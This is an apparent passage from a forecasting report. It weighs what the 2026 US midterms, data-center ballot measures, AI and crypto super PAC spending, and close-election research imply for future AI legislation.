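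Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument based on winning candidates in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, written for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. They found that at least 47 winning congressional candidates had backed a federal moratorium on data centers, and that 17 of them took seats from Republicans. They do not report how many candidates backed a moratorium and lost.

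In a Hart Research poll publicized by the advocacy group Climate Power, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). Xu and colleagues asked a different question, about which party was more focused on each subject, and Democrats led by 20 points on inflation and 21 on health care. Similar advantages on unrelated subjects suggest that voters preferred Democrats in general that year.

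Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, is more careful, though he writes for a group that campaigns against the industry. He concedes that high prices, the war and the usual midterm losses of the president's party were all reasons to expect a Democratic victory, and he bases his argument on its unexpected scale. But the unexpected part of the victory also has to be divided among causes, and the war and the cost of living were larger issues in every ranking above.

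A test like the health care study would be more convincing. Newsweek's ratings cover every sitting member, so a researcher could compare Republican boosters with Republican skeptics in similar districts and see whether the boosters lost more support. The comparison would be complicated by the fact that some Republicans changed position as the election approached. Husted, for example, sponsored a bill to protect consumers from the cost of grid upgrades for data centers, and Mills reports that Greg Abbott, the Texas governor who lost, had also grown more skeptical. If the most endangered incumbents shifted the most, they would be counted as skeptics, and the comparison would understate how much support the issue lost Republicans.

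### The data center ballot measures

On the same day, some places voted on the issue directly. A ballot measure has no candidates and usually no party label, so the factors that outweigh AI in a House race mostly disappear. Bonatesta counted 41 local measures on data centers in ten states, and the side opposed to development won 40.

Voters sided against data centers on 40 of the 41 measures. They approved 27 that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters defeated a proposal to require extra review of certain developments, including data centers. Several outlets misreported these results. Arria (2026) wrote in *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* that voters had approved 40 of 41 measures to rein in data centers. Houghtaling (2026) wrote in *10 States With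 Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* that the exception was a pro-data-center measure that passed.

The totals differ as well. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, published the day after the vote, listed 45 measures. The side favoring restrictions had won 33, led in six and lost one, and five had no results. Those figures came from a tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which started from Ballotpedia's list and added measures from county election offices, local reporting and another roundup, so its coverage was probably slightly broader.

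Slade and colleagues count 47 measures. They say in one place that all but one passed, with eight still being counted, and in another that 44 passed. Their total may combine Ballotpedia's 41 with the six local measures it recorded earlier in 2026. Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*, quotes a count of "nearly 40". In every version, only a handful of measures did not clearly go against data centers, so the disagreement hardly matters for a forecast. Ballotpedia's count is the best one to use because it describes each measure and its outcome.

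The 27 approvals are the stronger evidence. Voters who are unsure about a measure tend to vote no, which helps data center opponents when a measure would allow a data center and hurts them when it would ban one. The approvals included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 measures, including most of the rejected ones, were non-binding.

The margins were large. Slade and colleagues found 77 percent support for restriction across 265,967 votes. Miller's Illinois figures include nearly 80 percent against data centers in Joliet and between 74 and 83 percent in four townships. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in a discussion covered by Mills that the places passing restrictions showed little difference between Democrats and Republicans.

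Still, the measures justify a smaller update than a result of 40 out of 41 would on its own. About 266,000 votes is well under 1 percent of a midterm electorate, and 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio. The votes were held in places where somebody had proposed a data center or feared one enough to force a vote. An informed forecaster would also have expected most of the result. Gallup had found that seven in ten Americans opposed a data center in their area, a poll the month before had found 71 percent of Ohioans in favor of a temporary ban, and all six of the earlier local votes had gone the same way.

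#### From data centers to rules for advanced models

The sample question is about safety duties on AI developers, but opposition to data centers is mostly about other concerns, which Trapnell lists as water, electricity, land and noise. The Salata Institute at Harvard reported in *On data centers local vibes matter more than electricity prices* that the perceived effect on quality of life in the community was nearly three times as important to people's views as anything else it measured.

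Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* describes a test of whether AI itself is the problem. The pollsters mentioned AI in one version of their question and left it out of the other. When the question mentioned AI, 35 percent supported building data centers nationally and 55 percent opposed it. When it didn't, 37 percent supported it and 51 percent opposed it. The difference was minimal when the question was about building locally, so people seem to object about equally to a data center near their homes whether or not it is used for AI.

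Opposition to data centers may still reveal something about voters' views on AI. Persily thought that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centers, and Buchanan heard people in focus groups wonder whether the centers would expand surveillance. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls them "a convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future. If so, a vote against a data center is partly a vote about AI, billionaires and jobs, and some of that feeling could turn into support for a safety law. But because the vote reflects so many grievances at once, it is a poor guide to any one of them.

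Polls that ask about AI companies are more relevant. Buchanan said that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) found that midterm voters preferred the progressive position on AI to the conservative one by double digits, though they did the same on health care, corruption and most other subjects. Both polls suggest that voters support regulation, but neither shows that they would reward a member of Congress for passing it.

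The ballot results were nearly as likely if the statute fails as if it passes, so under Bayes' rule they should barely change the forecast. Suppose the forecaster gave a landslide against data centers a 95 percent chance if the statute passes and a 90 percent chance if it fails. The likelihood ratio is 95 / 90, or about 1.06, and her forecast that the statute will pass rises from 20 percent to just under 21. The same 41 votes deserve far more weight in a forecast of whether Ohio towns will keep blocking data centers.

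## How much outside spending changes a result

The AI groups spent more than $29 million on the New York primary, or over $300 for each voter Neyman had expected to turn out. To learn anything about voters from the result, a forecaster needs some idea of how many votes that money changed. The answer also matters for forecasting AI law, because an industry that can reliably decide elections has more influence in Congress.

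### Why win rates mislead

After the 2026 midterms, a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, told a newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. The AI group Leading the Future copied Fairshake's model of raising a very large fund, rewarding friendly candidates in both parties and attacking hostile ones, so it could plausibly make a similar claim.

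*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) sorts Fairshake's races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's side won all 74 races where it backed a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 where the outcome was in doubt. The total, 84 of 92, is close to the network's own count.

A group whose money had no effect could match this record. Suppose the 74 favorites had a 97 percent chance of winning on average, and the other 18 races were coin flips. The group would expect to win 0.97 × 74 + 0.5 × 18, or about 81 of the 92 races, a win rate of 88 percent. The industry also tended to back favorites in the previous cycle. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that 27 of the 39 candidates whom one crypto advocacy group endorsed in 2024 had at least a 90 percent chance of winning.

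The competitive races are a fairer test, but 18 of them are too few. If Fairshake's money had no effect and each race was a coin flip, the chance of its candidates winning exactly 10 would be about 17 percent. If the money raised each candidate's chance from 50 to 60 percent, the chance would also be about 17 percent. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the record barely helps a forecaster tell which is true.

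Counting dollars instead of races produces the opposite bias. It makes spending look ineffective or even harmful, because groups spend most where the outcome is in doubt or a favored candidate is in trouble. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent backed losing candidates, and some of its worst results in 2026 came in the races where it spent the most. In Ohio, the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, nearly five times what it spent on any other race, and he won.

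Ohio also shows that one result proves little. When Brown lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake claimed credit within hours. Two years later, after another expensive campaign against him, he won. Donald Trump carried Ohio easily in 2024, and Democrats gained nearly everywhere in 2026. That national swing is a more likely explanation for the different results than a sudden drop in the effectiveness of crypto advertising.

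### The final figures for 2026

| Spending | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All crypto and AI super PACs | about $250M | most of the money in competitive races backed losers |
| Fairshake, all races | $154.5M | about half backed losers |
| AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79M | mixed |
| Crypto groups, Ohio Senate | $64M | lost |
| Fairshake, Nebraska Senate | $13.5M | won |
| Crypto groups against Juliana Stratton, Illinois Senate primary | $10.3M | lost |
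| Leading the Future's affiliates, South Carolina Senate | $4.8M | lost |

The South Carolina figure comes from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026); White's count was nearly $4.1 million. By either count, this was the most the AI groups spent on a competitive general election, and they spent on few others. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two main AI networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million into the fight over Bores. As of late October, only 5 percent of their spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

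Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost, as you would expect from the national swing alone. Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, lost after Public First spent $600,000 against him, but so did many Republicans whom no AI group had attacked.

The industry's record looks better in primaries. On election night, White's *Election results* scored the earlier primaries in 88 seats where crypto and AI groups had spent money. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, but only 72 percent of the $133.8 million they spent was on the winning side. In competitive primaries and runoffs, crypto groups put $30.8 million of their $48.5 million behind winners. The better record in primaries could mean that money works better there, or that the groups are good at picking likely winners.

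### Comparisons that isolate the money

In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt estimated the effect of campaign spending by studying House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. The candidates' charm and local reputation and the district's usual leanings stay roughly the same from one race to the next, so he could compare the change in spending with the change in votes. An extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars, or about $250,000 today, gained a candidate roughly a third of a percentage point at most. Earlier studies had found effects about ten times as large for challengers, probably because strong challengers attract both money and votes.

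Levitt's estimate is probably too low for a race between newcomers because it comes from rematches. Voters in a rematch already know both candidates, so they have less to learn from advertisements.

Randomizing the advertisements is a cleaner method. In early 2006, the campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let Alan Gerber and three colleagues choose at random when its television and radio advertisements would start in each of 18 media markets. The campaign spent about $2 million on the advertisements, and pollsters interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. Support for Perry rose noticeably where the advertisements ran, but the effect had almost vanished within one or two weeks, according to *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti 2018). The test took place eleven months before the election, so it measured opinions rather than votes.

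#### Media-market borders

Spenkuch and Toniatti studied real votes instead, in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. American broadcasting rules assign each county to a television market, and campaigns buy time for a whole market at once. Voters in neighboring counties on opposite sides of a market boundary can therefore see very different numbers of political ads. Border counties contain on average only about 5 percent of a market's population, so campaigns are unlikely to choose their advertising with those counties in mind, and the difference in exposure is close to random.

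In one study, advertising had almost no effect on total turnout. But when the average citizen saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin improved by about half a percentage point.

*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) extended the border method to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. One example is a pair of Pennsylvania counties, Indiana and Cambria. Both are largely rural and gave Mitt Romney about 58 percent in 2012, but one gets its television from Pittsburgh and the other from Johnstown and Altoona. The paper also analyzed all counties with advertising data. As a check, it tested whether future advertisements appeared to affect past results, which would have exposed a flaw in the method, and found no such effect.

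| Office | Gain in vote share from 100 extra ads, in points | Gain from moving from a very large ad deficit to a very large lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 | 0.5 |
| Senate | 0.04–0.06 | 1.0 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | 1.35 |
| House | 0.08–0.09 | 0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | 1.6 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | 1.5 |

The table uses shares of the two-party vote. A one-point gain for one candidate is a one-point loss for the other, so the margin changes by twice the number in the table. The "very large" deficit and lead are three standard deviations below and above the average, levels that few campaigns experience.

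A single advertisement helps a candidate for state treasurer far more than it helps a presidential candidate. Sides and colleagues think this is because voters know less about the treasurer, which makes their minds easier to change. Spenkuch and Toniatti, however, concluded that advertisements in presidential races mostly change which party's supporters vote. If that were the main effect in every race, advertisements should help a party's candidates for every office by similar amounts. Sides and colleagues found that they do not, and that advertisements for one office had little effect on the others. The evidence for persuasion is therefore stronger in less prominent races, which matter more for this report.

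The estimated cost of a vote was about $365 in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. Advertisements aired in the summer had no effect on the November result, while those aired in September and October did. This fits the rapid decay of advertising effects in Texas.

#### Smaller effects in other experiments

Other experiments suggest more caution. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters through methods such as door-knocking, mail and phone calls. Their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. Early contact sometimes changed people's preferences, but the effect faded before election day. Few of these experiments involved television, so they do not directly contradict the border studies.

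Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, with about 34,000 participants and 49 advertisements. They showed some people a political advertisement and others an unrelated one, then asked everyone about the candidates. In results published in 2020, the average advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and vote choice by less than one percentage point. The effects were similarly small regardless of the advertisement's message or sponsor.

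This should make a forecaster skeptical of stories that one brilliant or disastrous advertisement decided an election. But Alex Bores was less well known than presidential candidates are, so the finding may apply less to his race.

#### Citizens United

Changes in the law provide evidence about all outside spending, not just television. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down bans on independent expenditures by corporations and unions. Nearly half the states had such bans, so the ruling changed the rules only in those states.

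Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams compared the two groups in 2016 and found that the ruling raised a Republican's chance of winning a state house seat by about 4 percentage points, and by 10 or more in several states. Nour Abdul-Razzak, Carlo Prato and Stephane Wolton made a similar comparison in 2020 and also found that Republicans gained in state legislatures.

These are large effects for a change in campaign finance law, and state house races get little enough attention for money to matter. But the effects come from a permanent change across thousands of races, which may also have affected who decided to run, so they can't be converted into a price per vote. The effect also couldn't have been seen in a single contest, since a candidate whose chance of winning rises from 50 to 54 percent still loses almost half the time.

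### Why primaries may be easier to move

The border estimates don't apply directly to the New York race, because Sides and colleagues removed primary advertisements from their data. There are good reasons to expect larger effects in primaries. In a general election, most people vote for their usual party almost regardless of the advertisements. In a primary, the candidates all belong to the same party and often agree on policy, and many voters know little about any of them.

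Kalla and Broockman found evidence that campaign contact did persuade voters in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where party labels offered no guidance. Turnout is also lower in primaries, so fewer votes decide the result. Tom Smith, a volunteer for Bores, calculated in June 2026 that about 2 percent of open-seat primaries are decided by 100 votes or fewer.

Still, heavy outside spending does not guarantee a win. In the 2022 Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon, outside groups spent $12.3 million in support of Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate who wanted to prevent pandemics. Most of it came from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Outside groups spent $1.7 million for Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, and she got about twice as many votes as Flynn. In the 2026 Illinois Senate primary, crypto groups spent $10.3 million against Stratton, and she won.

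Advertisements can introduce a candidate, but so can local endorsements and a record in office, which voters may trust more. Once most voters have seen the advertisements several times, further advertising probably adds little. Sides and colleagues found signs of diminishing returns only at very high levels of advertising, but advertising in the New York primary was that high.

### Did a super PAC buy the Iowa primary?

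Smith cited Iowa's 2026 Democratic Senate primary as evidence that advertisements work. Zach Wahls had led the polls by about 15 points before a super PAC spent around $10 million for Josh Turek, who won by about 25 points on 2 June. A 40-point shift in an electorate of about 192,000 is roughly 77,000 net votes, which Smith rounded to 75,000, or about $130 per net vote. Smith allowed that other developments probably helped Turek and suggested $200 as a more cautious figure.

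VoteVets, a Democratic super PAC that supports military veterans, spent $10 million on television, social media and mail, according to PBS's *Iowa Democrats to settle a competitive Senate primary*. By mid-April, each candidate's own campaign had spent only about $2.1 million. The four public polls from February and March had Wahls ahead by 7 to 18 points, so 15 points is a fair estimate of his starting lead, though it slightly favors the theory that the spending changed the result.

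The weak part of this argument is that it credits the money with the whole shift. In mid-March, the polling firm FM3 had Wahls ahead of Turek by 34 to 25, with 41 percent undecided. Six weeks later it had Turek ahead by 48 to 28. Wahls had lost only six points while Turek had gained 23, so most of Turek's gain apparently came from undecided voters. They would have had to choose someone anyway, and it is hard to know how they would have split without the advertisements.

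Turek had other advantages. MPR News (2026) reported that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and Tom Harkin, a former Iowa senator, backed him. Two candidates who had left the race also endorsed him. He was a Paralympic gold medalist and had won a state house seat in a district that voted for Trump, a strong selling point to Democrats desperate to win in November. The Gazette's *Campaign Almanac* (2026) reported in February that Republicans were circulating a poll apparently designed to help the Democrat they considered weaker.

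Jensen (2026) wrote in *Turek Continues to Hold Commanding Lead Over Wahls in Iowa Democratic Primary* that Turek had taken the lead in April "as voters became more familiar with him". Jensen's firm was polling for VoteVets, which had an interest in showing Turek ahead, but the final result confirmed the lead.

The timing is mixed evidence. VoteVets had spent over $2.5 million by early April, according to Iowa Starting Line, and two polls later that month had Turek ahead by 18 and 20 points. So a large part of the shift followed the first few million dollars. Later spending added only about five more points, unless the later advertisements were needed to stop the earlier ones from wearing off. The early money may therefore have achieved far more than the average price of $130 suggests, and the late money almost nothing.

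The advertisements decided the primary only if they gave Turek at least 48,600 net votes, his margin of victory. That is 63 percent of the 40-point shift, or one net vote for every $206 spent. At Smith's cautious estimate of $200 per net vote, the spending was just enough. If the advertisements caused half the shift, each net vote cost about $260 and Turek would have won narrowly without them. If they caused a quarter of it, each net vote cost about $520.

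NOTUS credited the $10 million with making the victory "partially possible", and the evidence supports little more than that. The Iowa result is good evidence that a large, one-sided campaign can move a primary between little-known candidates by ten points or more, but weaker evidence that VoteVets decided the nomination.

In Iowa's general election, by contrast, the two sides' outside spending was nearly equal. PaidForPolitics' *Iowa Senate 2026* (2026) counted $200.8 million in total, of which $103.7 million was on Turek's side, an advantage of only about $6.6 million. He won by about 57,000 votes. Dividing $103.7 million by his margin would make no sense, because the other side was also buying advertisements.

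### How many votes the money moved in New York

The Iowa price can't apply in Manhattan. At $130 per net vote, the $21 million for Bores would have moved over 160,000 votes, far more than the expected turnout. Television in New York is expensive and wasteful for a House candidate, because the market covers some 20 million people and the district has fewer than 800,000. Smith thought a $3,500 donation to Bores late in the campaign would gain about four votes, or roughly $900 per vote. Super PACs probably get less for their money, because broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rates before an election but can charge outside groups more.

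A reasonable range is therefore $1,000 to $10,000 per net vote. The low end applies if advertisements worked about as well as Smith believed, and the high end applies if voters had seen so many that most made no difference. The middle figure in the table below, $3,000, is only a guess. Positive numbers in the table are net votes for Bores.

| Cost of a net vote | $8M against Bores | $21M for Bores | Bloomberg's $10M for Lasher | All three together |
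|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −8,000 | +21,000 | −10,000 | +3,000 |
| $3,000 | −2,700 | +7,000 | −3,300 | +1,000 |
| $10,000 | −800 | +2,100 | −1,000 | +300 |

Lasher won by four points, or about 3,600 votes if turnout was near 90,000. If every dollar was equally effective, the outside money helped Bores slightly, and without it he would have lost by four to seven points.

But the dollars on each side may not have been equally effective. One voter told a canvasser that she was unlikely to support Bores because of his work at Palantir and Anthropic's help for his campaign. If many people felt this way, the money for Bores had less effect per dollar than the money against him. If it was half as effective, the combined spending would have lost him 750 to 7,500 net votes.

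The attacks may also have backfired. Smith quotes a fellow canvasser as saying that about half a dozen voters promised to support Bores within half a minute of hearing that one of Trump's biggest donors was paying for advertisements against him. The attacks also brought news coverage, which a working paper by Barari and a coauthor suggests can be worth as much as advertising. A lead over an opponent in television news mentions was associated with a gain of 2 to 3 points in county-level vote share, compared with 1 to 3 points for a similar lead in advertisements. If the attacks on Bores were half as effective as the rest of the money, the total effect was a gain of 700 to 7,000 net votes.

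So the net effect of outside spending plausibly ranged from about 7,500 votes against Bores to 7,000 for him, and was most likely near zero. Outside money as a whole could have decided the race only if advertisements won votes cheaply and were much more effective for one side than the other.

Taken alone, Leading the Future's $8 million attack was enough to defeat Bores if it moved votes for less than about $2,250 each, which is quite possible. But without the attack, other things would have been different too. Public First was spending partly in response to it, and the fight between the two networks brought Bores much of his fame. A forecaster can reasonably say that the attack may have decided the race while doubting that Bores would have won if neither network had got involved.

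### What to infer from one win or loss

The rule for dividing up a surprise, from the discussion of voters' views, also works for money. Suppose a forecaster believes that a $10 million advantage in outside spending moves the margin of a primary by 5 points, with a standard deviation of 4. In New York, Bores's side had an advantage of only about $3 million once Bloomberg's money is included. She would expect this to help him by 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Everything else in the race has a standard deviation of 8 points, so the money's share of any surprise is

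1.2² / (1.2² + 8²) = 1.44 / 65.44, or about 2 percent

Bores did four points worse than in the last poll. The forecaster should attribute about 0.09 points of that gap to the money being less effective than she thought, and lower her estimate of the effect of a $10 million advantage from 5 points to about 4.7.

If she forgot Bloomberg's money, she would think Bores's side had a $13 million advantage. The money's share of the surprise would rise to 30 percent and her estimate would fall to about 4.1, an update three times as large as the one she would make with Bloomberg included.

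Iowa deserves a bigger update because the spending was one-sided and the surprise was large. With Wahls ahead by 15 points and $10 million coming for Turek, she would have expected Turek to lose by 10. He won by 25, a surprise of 35 points. The standard deviation of 8 points suits polls taken shortly before a vote, but these were taken more than two months before the primary, with up to 41 percent undecided, so 20 points is more realistic. She would then attribute 16/416, or about 4 percent, of the surprise to the money, and her estimate of its effect would rise from 5 points to 6.3. With a standard deviation of 8, it would have risen to 12.

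Victories in safe seats should not change her estimate at all, because the candidate would have won without the money. Defeats like those in Ohio and South Carolina should change it a little, but only after she has subtracted the national swing and the effect of the other side's spending. The last poll in South Carolina was tied, so Graham's defeat is nearly as likely if the AI industry's $4.8 million gained two points as if it gained none.

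A better test of the AI groups' power would compare many similar primaries, some where they spent heavily and some where they stayed out for reasons unrelated to the candidates' chances. Such comparisons will be rare because the groups choose their races carefully. Until someone finds one, general research on advertising is a better guide to the effect of the groups' next $10 million than the result of any one race they spent on.

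## What changes when one candidate wins instead of another

Forecasters also need to estimate how AI law will change because the Manhattan district sent Lasher to Congress instead of Bores, apart from what the result shows about voters. Nobody can observe the Congress that would have included Bores, but political scientists have used thousands of narrow US elections to measure what usually follows when one type of candidate wins instead of another.

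### Close elections as natural experiments

A close-election regression discontinuity estimates the effect of electing one candidate instead of another by comparing places where a candidate barely won with places where a similar candidate barely lost. Chance events such as a rainstorm can decide very close elections, so this comparison comes near to the ideal test, which would assign seats at random. Comparing all districts that elected Democrats with all those that elected Republicans would not isolate the effect. These districts have different voters, incomes and histories, so their representatives would probably behave differently even if they all belonged to the same party.

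The method starts from a *running variable*, the number that determines who wins. In House elections this is usually the Democrat's share of the votes for the two main parties, and the *threshold* is 50 percent. A Democrat with 49.9 percent goes home, while a Democrat with 50.1 percent gets the whole seat. Researchers plot a later outcome, such as how liberally the district's representative votes, against the Democrat's share. Most features of a district change gradually along that scale. If the outcome jumps at 50 percent, the jump is the estimated effect of electing the Democrat:

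effect = average outcome just above 50% − average outcome just below 50%

This subtraction depends on a *continuity assumption*. Each district has two possible outcomes, one if the Democrat wins and one if the Republican wins, and researchers see only one of them. The average of each must change smoothly as the vote share passes 50 percent. If it does, researchers can use the districts that Democrats barely lost to estimate what would have happened, on average, if Democrats had also lost the districts they barely won.

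Lee (2008), in *Randomized experiments from non-random selection in U.S. House elections*, proved that luck decides the closest races under a fairly weak condition. Candidates may influence their vote as much as they like through talent, money and effort, as long as some luck remains and nobody controls the exact total. Researchers can test this by checking whether everything settled before election day, such as a district's income or its previous representative's record, looks the same just on either side of the winning threshold.

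Researchers must also choose a *bandwidth*, meaning how close a race has to be to count. Races within half a point of the threshold are very similar, but there are few of them, so the estimate is noisy. Widening the range to ten points adds many more races, but they are less alike. A common compromise is to fit a separate line or curve to the races on each side and measure the gap between the two at 50 percent.

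The estimate is an average over many districts, weighted toward those where a close race was likely. A district that reliably votes 80 percent Democratic gets almost no weight. As in Hanson's comparison of narrow wins and narrow losses, the estimate excludes whatever a victory reveals about voters. It also excludes reactions elsewhere in the country, because a surprising result that frightens politicians in other states frightens them equally in both groups of districts. It therefore measures only the effect of having a different person in the seat.

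### What a narrow win does for a party

Lee applied the method to House elections from 1946 to 1998. A party that barely won a seat was 40 to 45 percentage points more likely to win it in the next election than a party that barely lost, and its vote share in that election was about 8 points higher. Losing made a candidate about 43 points less likely to run again.

These figures measure the party's advantage, not the winning member's personal advantage, as the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in *Estimating the incumbent-party advantage and the incumbency advantage in House elections* (2005). Some narrowly elected members retire or run for another office, and their party may still benefit from having held the seat.

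One narrow race can therefore affect who represents a district for years. That matters for a forecast about AI law in 2035, but much less for the sample question, which closes before the next House election.

### Do voters affect policies or elect them?

Voters could influence Congress in two ways. Competition for votes might force candidates to compromise by moving toward the middle, in which case voters *affect* policy whoever wins. Or candidates might be unable to convincingly promise moderation, because nothing stops them from doing what they want once in office. Voters would then only *elect* a policy, by choosing between two people whose positions are already fixed.

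*Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) uses close House races from 1946 to 1995 to test whether voters influence the positions politicians take or only choose between them. A party that barely wins a seat in 1992, for example, has an advantage there in 1994, and much of that advantage is due to luck. If voters affect policy, a Democrat defending the seat in 1994 can be more liberal than a Democrat challenging a sitting Republican, because the challenger has to win over moderate voters. If voters only elect policy, both Democrats would vote the same way in Congress if they won. Holding the seat would still make the district's average voting record more liberal, but only because a Democrat would be more likely to win it again.

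To measure voting records, they used scores from the liberal group Americans for Democratic Action, which rates each member from 0 to 100 on about 20 prominent votes per Congress. They then split the total effect of a narrow Democratic win on the district's score one Congress later:

total effect = elect component + affect component

elect component = gap between the parties' scores × increase in the Democrats' chance of winning next time

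The total, the gap and the increase all come directly from the close races. The affect component is whatever is left over. In the 915 races where the Democrat got between 48 and 52 percent, the results were:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Total effect on the district's score, one Congress later | 21.2 points |
| Gap between Democratic and Republican winners' scores | 47.6 points |
| Increase in the Democrats' chance of winning next time | 0.48 |
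| Elect component (47.6 × 0.48) | 22.8 points |
| Affect component (21.2 − 22.8) | −1.6 points, statistically no different from zero |

The effect comes entirely from which candidate wins. Members who had reason to fear the next election did not vote more moderately than members who felt safer.

The result holds with other voting scores. With a measure that uses all roll-call votes, the total effect was −0.36 and the elect component −0.34. (The signs are negative because higher numbers on that scale are more conservative.) With the share of votes cast in agreement with the Democratic leader, both were 0.13. The pattern also held in each period when the data were split by decade. FORRT's replication database entry, *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, records a successful replication by Button in 2017.

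These results suggest that a forecaster should expect the winner of a narrow race to vote much as they would have after a comfortable victory, although commentators often predict that such winners will be cautious. The results also suggest that the size of the update should depend on how much the two candidates differ. The parties' winners were almost 48 points apart on a 100-point scale, so a general election can greatly change how a district's representative votes. Bores and Lasher belonged to the same party and had both backed the RAISE Act, so the gap between them on AI votes was probably close to zero.

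The study looks at votes on the House floor, which come at the end of a long process, and not at who drafted the bills. It also takes the candidates' views as given. Lee and colleagues suggested that if general elections do so little to change politicians' positions, primaries could matter more, because that is where parties determine the positions voters can choose between.

### When the more extreme candidate wins the primary

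The same comparison works inside a party, with the vote split between a primary's top two candidates as the running variable. Researchers can place candidates from left to right based on their donors. A candidate counts as more extreme if their donors also gave to members of Congress with more extreme voting records.

In House primaries from 1980 to 2010 between a relatively extreme candidate and a relatively moderate one, a narrow win for the extreme candidate cut the party's general-election vote share by 8 to 12 percentage points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 53 points. The damage to the party was still visible eight years later. When a more extreme Democrat won the nomination, the district's later voting record in Congress became more conservative on average, because a Republican was more likely to win the seat. Nominating a more extreme Republican made that record more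 liberal.

In districts that were safe for the party, both the penalty and the reversal almost disappeared. A forecaster should therefore check how safe the seat is before reading a primary as good or bad news for a cause. An uncompromising candidate's primary win in a swing district can make the policies they campaigned on less likely. New York's 12th is a safe district, so this did not apply there.

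These estimates concern candidates' overall left–right position. Nobody has made the same comparison for AI, where that position is a poor guide to a candidate's views on safety rules.

### Which party runs a state

State governments have passed most of the AI laws in the United States, so many AI forecasts depend on governors and state legislatures. *Incremental Democracy* (Caughey, Warshaw and Xu, 2017) measured how much state policy depends on which party controls them. It used a scale of how liberal each state's policies were in every year from 1936 to 2014, based on nearly 150 policies on taxes, welfare, labor, abortion, the environment and other subjects.

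Ohio's Democrats won the governorship and both houses of the legislature in 1948 but passed no major liberal policies over the next two years. North Carolina's Republicans won full control in 2012 and quickly cut unemployment insurance, repealed the estate tax and relaxed gun laws. Either case alone would badly mislead a forecaster about what usually happens.

On average, narrowly electing a Democratic governor instead of a Republican moved a state's policies by about 0.03 points on the scale in the governor's first year. One point on the scale corresponds to a difference of 14 percentage points in the share of policies on which a state has the liberal option, so the effect was about 0.4 percentage points, or one policy in 240. States typically differ by about 0.9 points on the scale, 30 times as much.

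Because many races decide control of a legislature, Caughey and colleagues counted how many seats the minority party was short of a majority, then combined its margins in that many of its closest defeats. If Democrats were two seats short and lost their two closest races by 3 and 4 points, their distance from a majority was √(3² + 4²) = 5. Narrowly winning the lower house moved policy by about 0.05 in the first year, but the effect was gone by the fourth.

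The effects have grown as the parties have moved apart, but they are still small. Since 1980, the effect of winning the governorship has averaged about 0.06, and by the end of the period the effect of winning the lower house had reached 0.08. According to Political Science Now's *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, related work by Caughey and Warshaw found that party control accounts for only a fraction of state policy's response to public opinion.

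Under their new Democratic governors, Texas, Ohio and Georgia are therefore unlikely to make broad policy changes quickly. The averages are a weaker guide to a single bill. A governor can decide alone whether to sign or veto a data center law, and that decision would hardly change an average over 150 mostly older policies.

### Whether close races are really coin flips

Caughey and Sekhon (2011) question whether luck decides close House races. In *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design*, they assembled more accurate data on House elections from 1942 to 2008 and found that narrow winners differed from narrow losers before anyone voted. Winners had more money and experience, and experts had usually predicted that they would win. Nearly three-quarters of the closest races went to the party that already held the seat.

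Earlier researchers had missed this because they fitted curves to many races that were not close, which smoothed over the anomaly near 50 percent. Caughey and Sekhon checked whether recounts or fraud after the vote could explain the anomaly, but the candidate who led in the first reported count almost always stayed ahead. They suspected that strong campaigns know when a race is close and have more resources to put into it. If they are right, the true advantage of the party holding a House seat could be a fraction of Lee's estimate, or even zero.

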